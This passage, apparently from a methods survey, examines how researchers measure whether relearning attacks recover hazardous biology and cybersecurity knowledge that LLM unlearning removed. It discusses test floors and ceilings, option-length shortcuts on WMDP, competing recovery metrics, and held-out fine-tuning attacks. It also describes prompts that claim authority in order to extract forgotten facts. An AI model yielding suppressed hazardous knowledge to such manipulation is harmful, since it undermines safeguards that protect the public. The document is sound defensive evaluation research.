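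A full recovery curve can also show that an advantage is temporary. At 1,030 million parameters, DETER took about nine times as many tokens as token filtering to reach the PubMed threshold. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining, about 16 million tokens, and also measured loss on the correct answers to medical questions. By the end, DETER and token filtering had converged on that measure, although DETER still had a higher loss than document filtering.

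The choice of test also matters, because models can regain the ability to predict medical papers before they can answer medical questions. In the experiment with 521-million-parameter models, Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on correct medical answers when it reached the PubMed threshold. The table shows how much that loss exceeded the unfiltered model's, so zero would mean full recovery.

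| Method | Excess loss on medical answers before the attack | Excess loss at the PubMed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| RMU after filtering | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The attack had fully succeeded by the PubMed measure, but none of the models had caught up on medical questions, and the filtered model had become slightly worse at them. Part of the early improvement on PubMed may come from learning how biomedical papers are written, which lowers loss on such text without teaching many facts.

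This may help to explain why filtering looks weak in *DETER* and strong in *Deep Ignorance*. The largest filtered model in *DETER* reached its threshold after 0.10 million tokens, whereas *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models still resisted after 305 million, about 3,000 times as many. *DETER* measured loss on scientific text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured correct answers to questions about biological threats. But *Deep Ignorance* also used models more than six times as large, with a different filter and subject, so the choice of test is probably only part of the reason.

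Some models do not reach the threshold within the budget. Researchers should record such a result as, for example, "more than 305 million tokens" rather than 305 million. Leaving these models out would remove the most resistant ones from the comparison. A curve still shows their partial recovery, but it needs closely spaced measurements early in the attack, because a model such as the RMU version in *DETER* can recover within four steps. Testing only every 100 steps would give RMU, filtering and even DETER the same result.

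## Can the test register recovery at both ends of its scale?

A recovery curve may stay flat because the knowledge isn't returning, or because the model's score is already near the lowest or highest value the test can produce (its floor or ceiling). Near either limit, real differences in knowledge produce smaller differences in score. This especially affects comparisons across model sizes, since small models often score near the floor and large ones near the ceiling.

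### Weak models near the floor

Suppose unlearning lowers a weak model's score on a four-option test from 30% to 26%, and a strong model's from 75% to 27%. An attack that restores all the lost knowledge would add four points to the weak model's score and 48 to the strong model's.

Random error can easily hide a change of four points. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical error from using a limited number of questions, is

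√(p × (1 − p) / n).

For the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the standard error is about 1.2 points at a score of 26% and 1.3 points at 30%. If the two scores' errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The weak model's whole range is therefore little more than two standard errors wide, compared with almost 28 for the strong model.

Partial recovery is even harder to detect. If the attack restores half of what each model lost, the strong model gains 24 points and the weak one gains two, which is about one standard error. A test would need about 7,700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that two-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating the attack with new random seeds averages out some lucky guesses, but it can't widen the four-point range. A researcher who interpreted the undetected gain as resistance to the attack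 would wrongly conclude that unlearning protects small models better.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried multiple-choice and open-ended medical tests on their smaller models, but even the unfiltered models were too weak to show whether filtering worked. They had already chosen an education-focused web corpus because 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on the ordinary version did poorly on such tests. They used the tests only at 1.8 billion parameters, so their finding that RMU becomes less robust as models get larger relies on text loss and was not checked against test scores across sizes.

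The floor also depends on how researchers treat unreadable answers. When Jang and colleagues scored the RMU model's unreadable answers by the probabilities the model gave the four answer letters, accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing, so better formatting alone would probably have revealed little knowledge on those questions. Two scores near the floor are comparable only if researchers used the same scoring rule for both.

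### Strong models near the ceiling

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on the same medical exams. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the smaller models scored between 67.5% and 94.0%, while the larger models all scored within 5.9 points of each other. The larger models may really be more alike, but their scores would also be close together if the exam had too few hard questions.

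Scores on WMDP are already fairly high. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b on the biology questions, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points. These scores are too close for the test to show any difference in what the two models know.

A ceiling can also hide recovery late in an attack. Suppose a large model relearns the more common facts within 20 steps and reaches 95%, then stays there while it relearns rarer facts that no question covers. A smaller model that climbs from 40% to 70% over those later steps will seem to recover faster. The near-maximum score of the largest Qwen2.5 model in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* may reflect the same limit.

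An attack's maximum score may be well below 100% if its training text doesn't cover the test. *SHRED* (2026) looked for distinctive words from WMDP's correct answers in the accompanying forget corpora. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidental. Fine-tuning on the cybersecurity corpus may revive other facts the model once knew, but it probably can't teach all of the tested ones. If recovery levels off on the cybersecurity questions, the limit may therefore come from the attack text.

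### Equal points are not equal changes

A common remedy for compression near the ceiling is to convert scores to log-odds. For a score p, this is

log(p / (1 − p)),

using the natural logarithm. A rise from 50% to 60% is a change of 0.41, and a rise from 90% to 94% is a change of 0.55. The second rise is smaller in points but removes two-fifths of the remaining errors, compared with one-fifth for the first.

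The same compression affects the probability of a single word. When that probability is near 1, a large change in the word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, barely changes the probability. The MASC unlearning method therefore works with logits.

Log-odds are most useful for open-ended tests, where guessing adds almost nothing, and for comparing models that score well above the floor. On a four-option test, a score of 25% counts as modest success in log-odds, although a model can reach it by guessing. Rearranging the earlier formula for random guessing gives the proportion of answers a model knows, (p − c) / (1 − c). The last column of the table applies this correction before taking log-odds.

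| Change in score | Gain in points | Change in log-odds | Change in log-odds after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% to 30% | 4 | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 90% to 94% | 4 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

After the correction, the middle and top rises are almost equal, and the rise near the floor is about three times as large as either. But that large figure is unreliable, because one standard error below 26% is about 24.8%, where the corrected proportion is negative and its log-odds are undefined. For scores within two or three standard errors of guessing, the correction mostly magnifies noise.

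The guessing formula has some support. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) gave four models questions with two, three, five and ten options, and the formula fitted their accuracy well (R² of at least 0.94). The fit also included questions with one option, where every model must score 100%, and including them probably made the fit look better. The formula still fails if the options themselves help a model that doesn't know the answer.

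### Questions with clues in the options

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. When they showed three models the options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's reported training cutoff precedes WMDP's release, so memorising the test is unlikely to explain its score.

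The researchers made a more robust subset of 868 questions by removing the 405 that all three models answered correctly. By random guessing, all three would have answered about 20 questions correctly, so very few of the 405 were removed through luck. The researchers made a second subset from the original 1,273 questions by excluding 197 that require the options to be visible. For the remaining 1,076, they scored each option's text separately and took the one with the highest average probability per unit of length as the model's answer.

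| Model | All questions | Removed shortcut questions | Robust subset | Options scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Removing the shortcut questions lowered the scores by 8 to 10 points without changing the order of the models. Scoring the options separately had a larger effect, erasing Gemma-3 4B's eight-point lead over the unfiltered model and moving Tulu-3 8B ahead of Llama 3.1 8B. A comparison of prior knowledge could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which of these two versions of the test it used.

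Some of the excluded shortcut questions still measure biological knowledge. The stronger of O'Brien and colleagues' two pretraining filters lowered accuracy on the shortcut questions by 24 points, from 73.3% to 49.1%, but by only 8.5 points on the robust subset. A model may need some biology to recognize the plausible option, even without seeing the question. Excluding these questions therefore makes clues less useful, but also discards some evidence of the knowledge that filtering removed.

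A relearning attack may teach a model to use such clues. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 WMDP cybersecurity questions after attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where the attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. If length made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 9% of the time. The researchers considered answer length only after asking another model to find patterns in the results, which makes a chance finding more likely.

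### Whether stronger models gain more from clues

Larger models seem better at choosing an answer from the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four models on three benchmarks without showing them the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, and larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones. The four models came from different developers, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

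Newer reasoning models may benefit as well. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that when models saw only the answer options, reasoning before answering raised their accuracy about half the time. The models' written reasoning included attempts to infer the missing question, which is a more demanding strategy than picking the longest option.

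When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options, the larger models' average lead grew from 10.1 points to 13.4, and it widened for all six developers. The options had helped the smaller models more, in points, so visible options don't necessarily exaggerate the advantage of larger models.

Whether the larger models' lead grows or shrinks without answer options depends on the scale. The reported averages imply scores of about 87% for the larger models and 77% for the smaller ones with options, and about 58% and 44% without. Removing the options widens the lead from about 10 to 14 percentage points but shrinks it from about 0.71 to 0.54 in log-odds. The ceiling may therefore have hidden part of the lead on the multiple-choice version. These results don't establish which group gains more from clues, and none of the models had undergone unlearning.

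A direct check is to test every model on the answer options alone before unlearning, after unlearning and after the attack. If accuracy on this test rises with the ordinary score, better use of clues in the options may explain part of the apparent recovery. But the check can't fully separate the use of clues from knowledge, because a model can sometimes infer the question from the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 70B invented an answerable question from the options and then chose the correct answer. In 42% of them, the invented question had the same meaning as the original.

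### Measuring the probability of the correct answer

A continuous score can register changes too small to alter which option a model chooses. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi used loss on correct medical answers because accuracy can stay near chance in small models. They gave the models no options and averaged the loss over the tokens of each answer. A comparison between model families that split text into tokens differently should average the loss over bytes or characters instead.

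A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model has usable knowledge. If the probability of a one-token answer rises from 0.1% to 1%, the loss falls by 2.3, which looks like a large improvement. But the model would still give that answer only once in a hundred attempts, and someone who didn't already know it would have no easy way to pick it out.

Comparing the correct answer with plausible wrong ones keeps researchers from mistaking a general rise in the probability of all the options for recovered knowledge. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) found that changing the prompt produced such a rise in some models without improving their accuracy. But if researchers record only whether the model ranks the correct answer first, the test again has a floor, because it misses gains too small to move that answer into first place.

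Scoring by letter or by answer text can change the measured outcome of an attack. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that fine-tuning restored the original model's accuracy when the score used the most probable letter, but similar attacks did not produce comparable recovery when it used the most probable answer text. The attack may have mainly restored the ability to choose letters, or the text-based score may have missed knowledge that the model could express in another way.

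Loss can also favour a particular defence. Rathi and Radford warn that one form of token filtering has an advantage on this measure because it directly removes the loss on medical tokens from training. In *DETER*, before the attack on the 521-million-parameter models, the DETER method had raised PubMed loss by 11.1 and RMU had raised it by only 3.3, although the two methods had similar effects on medical answers. PubMed loss alone would suggest that the DETER model had far less medical knowledge than its test answers indicate.

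### Open-ended questions and a wider range of difficulty

Open-ended questions remove the clues in the options and leave strong models more room to improve. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options. But weak models may then score close to zero, which creates a new floor. The score also depends on a judge that can recognise correct answers in different words. Nananukul and Kejriwal used another language model as the judge, and a human expert who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49.

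Open-ended questions can also introduce a new confound. The two models specialised for medicine lost 40.0 and 37.6 points when the answer options were removed, more than any of the other models. Switching to open-ended questions could therefore change the apparent effect of size if only one of the compared models had been specialised in this way.

Another remedy is to include questions with a wide range of difficulty. All twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's main models got the same 47.1% of the questions right and the same 3.5% wrong, so only about half of the questions distinguished them. Researchers can choose a better mixture by first testing the questions on models that won't appear in the final comparison. This is difficult when the forget set is small, because discarding the easiest and hardest questions raises the standard error. Questions that separate the models before unlearning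 may also separate them poorly during an attack.

Item response models use differences in difficulty to place models and questions on a common scale. A simple version gives the probability of a correct answer as

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. Suppose that c is 25% and an attack raises a from 0 to 1. The probability of a correct answer rises by about 17 points on a question of difficulty 0, but by only 5 points on one of difficulty 3 and 2 points on one of difficulty −3. The formula treats all three as the same gain in ability. It can't recover precise information if every question is much too hard or too easy.

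Fitting such a model requires answers from many language models, and the simple version assumes the same questions are relatively hard for all of them. Unlearning can break that assumption by removing an easy fact while leaving an obscure one, and an attack may restore facts in yet another order. Researchers need to check that the difficulties estimated before unlearning still fit the answers afterwards. If they don't, a single ability score will misrepresent what each model has recovered.

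## Should recovery be reported in points or as a proportion?

A recovery experiment produces three scores for each model, and researchers usually reduce them to one number. Even when the test works well across its whole scale, the formula they choose can reverse a comparison between models.

### Four measures and the questions they answer

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | R − U | How many points did the attack add? |
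| Relative increase | (R − U) / U | How large is the gain compared with the score after unlearning? |
| Restored share | (R − U) / (B − U) | How much of the removed performance did the attack bring back? |
| Chance-corrected ratio | (R − c) / (B − c) | How much of the model's original margin above guessing does the attacker end up with? |

The next table applies all four to the invented pair of models from the first section. They scored 50% and 70% before unlearning, both scored 30% afterwards, and they scored 45% and 55% after the attack, on a test where guessing scores 25%. In the last column, the experimenter stops unlearning the larger model earlier, at 38%, and the attack still brings it to 55%.

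| Measure | Smaller model, U = 30% | Larger model, U = 30% | Larger model, U = 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | 15 points | 25 points | 17 points |
| Relative increase | 50% | 83% | 45% |
| Restored share | 75% | 63% | 53% |
| Chance-corrected ratio | 80% | 67% | 67% |

When both models start the attack at 30%, the larger one looks more vulnerable by absolute gain and relative increase, but less vulnerable by restored share and the chance-corrected ratio. With lighter unlearning, the larger model also looks less vulnerable by relative increase. Its absolute gain falls by eight points, although its score after the attack is unchanged. Only the chance-corrected ratio stays the same, because it doesn't use U.

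Absolute gain is the easiest measure to understand, but it depends on how much the model lost. Unlearning took only 20 points from the smaller model, so an attack that only reversed it could not have produced the larger model's gain of 25. A small gain can also mean that unlearning left much of the knowledge in place. When Xiao and colleagues tested their baseline method on questions about the dates of world events, the attack raised Gemma2-9B from 30.0% to 36.3% and Qwen3-8B from 39.4% to 40.6%. Qwen finished about four points higher despite gaining about five points less. The results for these two models don't include B, so readers can't tell how much of Qwen's 39.4% was knowledge that unlearning had failed to remove.

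Relative increase is useful to an auditor who has tested a model only with ordinary questions and wants to know how much that test understated the leak. If the model gave 4% of the forgotten facts before an attack and 20% afterwards, the ordinary test missed four-fifths of what an attacker could get. But more thorough unlearning can look worse on this measure. If a better method had lowered the first score to 2% and the attack still reached 20%, the relative increase would rise from 4 to 9, although the attacker would end up with no more facts. Relative increase is also undefined when U is zero.

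Relative increases from different kinds of test aren't comparable either. On a four-option test, a model that starts at the guessing score of 25% can at most quadruple its score, which is a relative increase of 3. On an open-ended test, a model that starts at 1% can reach a relative increase of 99.

Restored share measures how well unlearning withstood the attack, and it adjusts for differences in how much each model lost. But it can exceed 100%. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, gradient ascent lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on biology questions from 64.0% to 29.0%, and the attack raised it to 69.0%, a restored share of 114%. The attack can't have restored more than unlearning removed, so the excess must come from something else, such as new learning, practice with the test or chance on a small set of questions. The share is also meaningless when unlearning fails. Qwen3-32B scored 70.8%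 before RMU, 71.9% after it and 72.0% after the attack by Ataee and Triantafillou, which gives a restored share of −9%.

The chance-corrected ratio handles that case sensibly. It gives Qwen3-32B about 103%, which correctly indicates that the attacker has everything the model originally knew. It can't show whether the attack did any work, though, because it combines what unlearning left behind with what the attack restored. If u is the share of the original margin that remains after unlearning, (U − c) / (B − c), and S is the restored share, the ratio equals

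u + (1 − u) × S.

For the smaller model in the example, u is 20% and S is 75%, so the ratio is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 80%. If unlearning lowers a model's score exactly to the guessing level, u is zero and the two measures are equal.

### When the guessing score is unknown

For scores based on word overlap, the guessing score c is not known in advance, and assuming it is zero can badly distort the result. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports scores for Llama-3.2-1B models retrained without the TOFU authors that the other models had to forget. The retrained models had never seen the answers to questions about those authors, but still scored between 0.38 and 0.41 on ROUGE.

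BLADE, the unlearning method proposed in the same work, lowered the score on the smallest forget set to 0.04, far below the retrained model's 0.41. An attack that raised it to 0.41 would produce a relative increase of about 10, though the model would then only match one that had never read the biographies. The chance-corrected ratio would be zero with c set to 0.41, but 46% with c set to zero and an original score of 0.90.

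The right value of c can also change with model size. In the Qwen2.5 experiments by Di Gennaro and colleagues, the largest model scored more than twice as high as the smallest before either had seen the TOFU biographies. Each size therefore needs its own reference model, because a single low value of c for all sizes would count part of the larger model's general fluency as recovered knowledge.

A similar problem arises on multiple-choice tests when unlearning lowers U below chance. In the cybersecurity experiments by Xiao and colleagues, one method lowered Llama-3.1-8B from 57.6% to 20.2%, and the attack raised it to 37.2%. Almost five of the 17 points gained only brought the model back to chance. The attack restored 45% of the 37.4 points lost, but the chance-corrected ratio is 37%.

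### How the measure changed a published trend

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, by Aakriti Shah, Yifan Hu and Thai Le, compares OPT-2.7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. Its main question is whether facts with many connections to other facts are more likely to survive unlearning, but it also examines how recovery changes with model size. The attack used a new prompt and no fine-tuning.

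Shah, Hu and Le used 300 prompts about Harry Potter and 300 about United States senators who served between 2000 and 2010. GPT-4 rewrote each prompt in three ways, adding an emotional appeal, a logical argument or a claim to authority. In the authority version of a question about Draco Malfoy's Hogwarts house, for example, the user claims to be a Hogwarts records official seeking confirmation. Three language models then judged how much of each response was factual, and a fourth settled disagreements. U is the score for the original prompts, and R is the score for the authority prompts.

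The two unlearning methods were WHP and GA+KL. WHP, named after the earlier paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to replace the forgotten facts with generic continuations. GA+KL combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's output on other text. The unlearned models kept 93% to 95% of their general capability, so a general loss of capability is unlikely to explain the results.

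For Harry Potter under GA+KL, the authority prompts added almost the same number of points for all four models: 16.3 for OPT-2.7B, 16.3 for Llama-2-7B, 17.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.7 for Llama-2-13B. The relative increase, however, falls from about 3.8 for the smallest model to 1.0 for the largest. Shah, Hu and Le report a correlation of −0.96 between relative increase and the logarithm of parameter count.

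Repeating the calculation with absolute gains, which the paper does not do, gives a correlation of only about −0.26. The fitted line falls by about a third of a point between the smallest and largest models.

The difference arises because the relative increase divides each model's gain by its score after unlearning. On the original prompts, that score was about 4% for OPT-2.7B and about 16% for Llama-2-13B, so two nearly equal gains make the larger model's recovery look almost four times smaller. The gains differ by only 4%, and the rest of the apparent trend comes from the larger model having kept more after unlearning. Using the relative increase to measure robustness would therefore mistake the larger model's incomplete unlearning for robustness.

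An earlier version of the paper, which covered only Harry Potter and WHP, suggested that larger models develop more robust suppression. It based this on relative increases of 128% for OPT-2.7B and 15% for Llama-2-13B. The revised version examines whether that pattern depends on the subject. For Harry Potter, the correlation between model size and relative increase is −0.92 under WHP and −0.96 under GA+KL. For politicians, the correlations are +0.87 and −0.12. With only four models, the −0.96 correlation is the only one significant at the 5% level.

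The politicians results under GA+KL change even more when recalculated in points. Relative increase has almost no correlation with model size, but absolute gain correlates with it at about +0.99. The larger models gained more points but also began the attack with higher scores, so dividing gain by starting score removed the trend. For Harry Potter, the gains were nearly flat across model sizes, and the same division created a trend.

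### What the scores before unlearning add

The paper's appendix reports the drop caused by unlearning, B − U, rounded to whole points. Dividing the gains by these drops gives the share of the drop that was restored for Harry Potter under GA+KL.

| Model | Absolute gain | Drop from unlearning | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 16.3 points | 34 points | 48% |
| Llama-2-7B | 16.3 points | 37 points | 44% |
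| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 points | 42 points | 40% |
| Llama-2-13B | 15.7 points | 41 points | 38% |

Restored share also falls with size, and its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count is again about −0.96. But it falls by only about a fifth from the smallest model to the largest, while relative increase falls by almost three-quarters. The two correlations are the same because correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. A study that reports only the correlation therefore leaves out how large the decline is.

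Adding the drop to U gives an approximate B, so the smallest and largest models can be compared on every measure. The table uses c = 0, which is reasonable for questions about names and events but hasn't been checked for this scoring method.

| Measure, Harry Potter under GA+KL | OPT-2.7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before unlearning (B) | about 38% | about 57% |
| Score after unlearning (U) | about 4% | about 16% |
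| Score with authority prompts (R) | about 21% | about 31% |
| Absolute gain | 16.3 points | 15.7 points |
| Relative increase | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Restored share | 48% | 38% |
| Chance-corrected ratio | about 54% | about 55% |

The larger model can therefore look much more robust, somewhat more robust, equally robust or more dangerous, depending on the row. The authority prompts recovered a smaller share of what unlearning had removed from the larger model, but unlearning had also left more knowledge in place. These differences nearly cancel in the chance-corrected ratio. An attacker would get about ten points more from the larger model, mainly because it started with more knowledge.

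For politicians under GA+KL, the restored share shows the opposite trend. Absolute gains rose with model size, while the drop from unlearning was 34 points for OPT-2.7B and only 27 for Llama-2-13B, so the larger model must have regained a larger share of what it lost. Using one measure consistently would still have given different answers for the two subjects.

These restored shares are rough because the drops were measured with direct questions, so the calculation compares an authority-prompt score after unlearning with a direct-question score before it. If claiming authority also makes the original model answer more fully, some of the gain has nothing to do with removed knowledge. The proper comparison would measure B with the same authority prompts.

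The published figures also imply different starting scores for the same model. Both unlearning methods started from Llama-2-13B, so adding the drop to U should give the same B for both. For politicians, the sum is about 35% under WHP and about 47% under GA+KL, a gap far too large to come from rounding.

That discrepancy matters most where unlearning removed little. Under WHP, Llama-2-13B scored 30.3% on the original politicians prompts, after a drop of only 5 points, and 48.7% on the authority prompts. The restored share is 18.4 / 5, or 368%, but it is 110% if B was really 47%. The gain is 18.4 points either way, but uncertainty about B changes the share by a factor of more than three.

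### Why small denominators make ratios unstable

Rounding alone can have a large effect. A drop reported as 5 points could be anything from 4.5 to 5.5, so the share of 368% could lie anywhere between about 335% and 409%. Random error in the scores adds to this. If the errors in B, U and R are independent, the standard error of the restored share S is approximately

√(σ_R² + (1 − S)² × σ_U² + S² × σ_B²) / (B − U),

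where each σ is the standard error of the score named beside it. The numerator changes little from one model to another on the same test, so the uncertainty depends mostly on B − U.

The next table shows the weak and strong models from the previous section, assuming an attack restores half of what each lost on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| B, U and R | 30%, 26%, 28% | 75%, 27%, 51% |
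| B − U | 4 points | 48 points |
| Standard errors of B, U and R | 1.28, 1.23 and 1.26 points | 1.21, 1.24 and 1.40 points |
| Restored share | 50% | 50% |
| Standard error of the share | 39 percentage points | 3.4 percentage points |

The weak model's result is compatible with both no recovery and complete recovery, although its three scores are about as precise as the strong model's. The formula probably understates the uncertainty, because it is accurate only when errors are small compared with the denominator. Here the denominator is the measured drop of 4 points, which has a standard error of 1.8. In about 13% of repeated experiments, the measured drop would be below 2 points, which would more than double the share recovered if the measured gain stayed the same. In about 1%, the model would appear to have lost nothing or to have improved, and the share would be undefined or have the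 wrong sign.

When models answer the same questions at all three stages, their errors are partly correlated, so the standard error of the restored share is usually smaller than the one the formula gives. Researchers can estimate it by resampling the questions with replacement and recalculating the share. If the denominator is close to zero in many resamples, the restored share isn't worth reporting for that model. Choosing a minimum drop before the experiment, say 20 points, also prevents researchers from excluding only the results they dislike. With a 20-point drop, the standard error for a half-restored model on this test would be about 8 percentage points.

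Relative increase has the same weakness when U is small. With 300 prompts, random variation between prompts could give OPT-2.7B's Harry Potter score of about 4% a standard error of up to 1.2 points. If R stayed the same, moving U by that amount in either direction would put the relative increase anywhere from 2.8 to 5.6. The equivalent range for Llama-2-13B is 0.8 to 1.3. The apparent trend therefore depends heavily on the OPT-2.7B value, which is the least stable in the comparison.

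Absolute gains avoid this magnification, but they are still uncertain. Their standard errors could be as much as 2.6 points for OPT-2.7B and 3.4 points for Llama-2-13B. The two models' gains differ by only 0.6 points, but the true difference could be several points in either direction. It is therefore safer to say that the Harry Potter gains show no visible trend with size than to say that size has no effect.

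Averaging ratios also gives the most weight to the model with the lowest starting score, whose ratio is often the least reliable. Suppose one model rises from 4% to 20% and another from 16% to 32%. Their relative increases are 4.0 and 1.0, which average 2.5, but their mean score rises from 10% to 26%, a relative increase of 1.6. A single restored share of 368% would dominate an average in the same way.

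### Reporting all three scores

Researchers should report B, U and R for every model, along with c, the number of questions and the uncertainty of each score. Readers can then calculate all four measures, but they can't calculate the scores from one measure alone. A gain of 15 points could mean a rise from 25% to 40% or from 80% to 95%, and a restored share of 50% could mean that the attack restored 2 points or 40. Researchers also need to measure B with the same questions, prompt style and scoring rule as R.

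This takes only two more columns than a table of gains, and it reveals failures. A high U shows that unlearning didn't work, and an R above B suggests that the attack did more than restore old knowledge. If the models start the attack at the same U, absolute gain and relative increase rank them in the same order.

A headline measure is still useful if it fits the purpose of the study. Restored share suits testing how well an unlearning method lasts, if the method removed enough to measure. Absolute gain suits comparing several attacks on one unlearned model, because B and U are the same for all of them. Relative increase is the hardest to justify for comparing model sizes, because less thorough removal makes the result look better. Researchers should choose the main measure before seeing the results, or they may pick the one that shows the clearest trend.

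### When the final score is enough

R is usually the most relevant number for deciding whether to release a model. Someone who obtains hazardous knowledge from a model is just as dangerous if the model kept half of that knowledge throughout the unlearning. The larger model in the invented example is therefore the greater hazard, even though its restored share is lower. R is also more precise than any measure that subtracts or divides scores. For the strong model above, the standard error of R is 1.4 points, compared with about 1.9 for the absolute gain.

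Xiao and colleagues make a similar argument about comparing methods. They warn that the gap between U and R is hard to interpret when methods start from different scores, and they measure recovered knowledge by accuracy on held-out questions after the attack. Their biology results include a case where the two measures lead to different conclusions. They combined RMU and CIR with either their own technique, MCU, or sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which searches for weights where small changes have little effect on the training objective.

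| Method | After unlearning (U) | After the attack (R) | Absolute gain | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU with CIR and SAM | 24.2% | 33.0% | 8.8 points | 57.2% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 7.3 points | 63.5% |

The version with MCU gained less from the attack but finished with a higher score on the hazardous questions than the version with SAM. Judged by R, the version with SAM protected better, though the test had only about 29 questions. It also lost general ability compared with the original model, which scored 65.1% on MMLU. A developer would need to know both R and the loss of general ability to choose between them.

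R doesn't measure how much a method removed, so a method can look good merely because the model knew little. A small model that never learned much biology might score 30% after an attack even without unlearning. A low score supports releasing the model whatever its cause, but without B it is not evidence that the unlearning worked.

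## Did the attack recover old knowledge or teach it anew?

A model can also score well after an attack because the attack taught it the answers. If an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on the whole forget set and then tests it on the same facts, the model will eventually answer correctly whether or not any old knowledge survived, so R mixes recovery with new learning.

This confounds comparisons between model sizes if larger models learn new facts from fewer examples. A larger model would then gain more from the same attack even after perfect unlearning, and its faster learning would look like less thorough unlearning. Fine-tuning on TOFU seemed to teach the largest Qwen2.5 model more than the smallest, which is some evidence that larger models learn faster, but the size of the effect in a relearning attack is uncertain.

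### Testing on facts the attacker didn't use

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced an attack that doesn't train the model on the facts used to test it. They unlearn two groups of facts, T and V, then fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. If unlearning hid all the facts in the same way, making T accessible again should also make V accessible, whereas training on T should not help if the facts were erased.

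The design assumes that the groups share no information. For a model that never learned either group, training on T should leave accuracy on V unchanged. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for instance, doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. Deeb and Roger define removal in a similar way. Let Y be the answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

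I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should not differ in any predictable way.

Few ready-made forget sets meet this condition. WMDP contains near-duplicates and groups of questions that test the same skill, so Deeb and Roger removed questions that looked similar. That left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, though many of the discarded ones could probably have been kept safely. Xiao and colleagues used the same held-out attack and also had few test questions.

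Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B. They divided each dataset into five groups of 157 questions, fine-tuned on four and tested on the fifth. They compared RMU, training on incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on other text. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after the attack / accuracy of the original model on V after the same attack.

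The recovery rate was above 88% for every method when unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Since the attack data didn't contain the tested answers, most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

Attacking the original model as well helps because any benefit from practising the test format should raise both accuracies. But the recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, which matters when models differ in size. Suppose the original models score 40% and 80% on a four-option test after the attack, and unlearning erases everything, so both unlearned models guess and score 25%. The recovery rate would be 63% for the weaker model and 31% for the stronger one, although neither recovered anything. Subtracting 25 points from each accuracy before dividing would give zero for both.

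Low accuracy on V doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Unlearning might hide each fact separately, and then exposing T would leave V hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation with random names and birth years. They first taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers. They then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, while training it to keep others. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 32%, and the held-out attack raised it to 92%. The attack worked even against fairly selective hiding, though in an artificial case. It is unknown whether it works equally well at every model size.

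### How to read a small held-out gain

JensUn, an unlearning method that trains a model to answer forgotten questions with "No idea", did much better on a test of this kind. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 forget questions about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They made the model unlearn all five subjects, fine-tuned it on two and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three.

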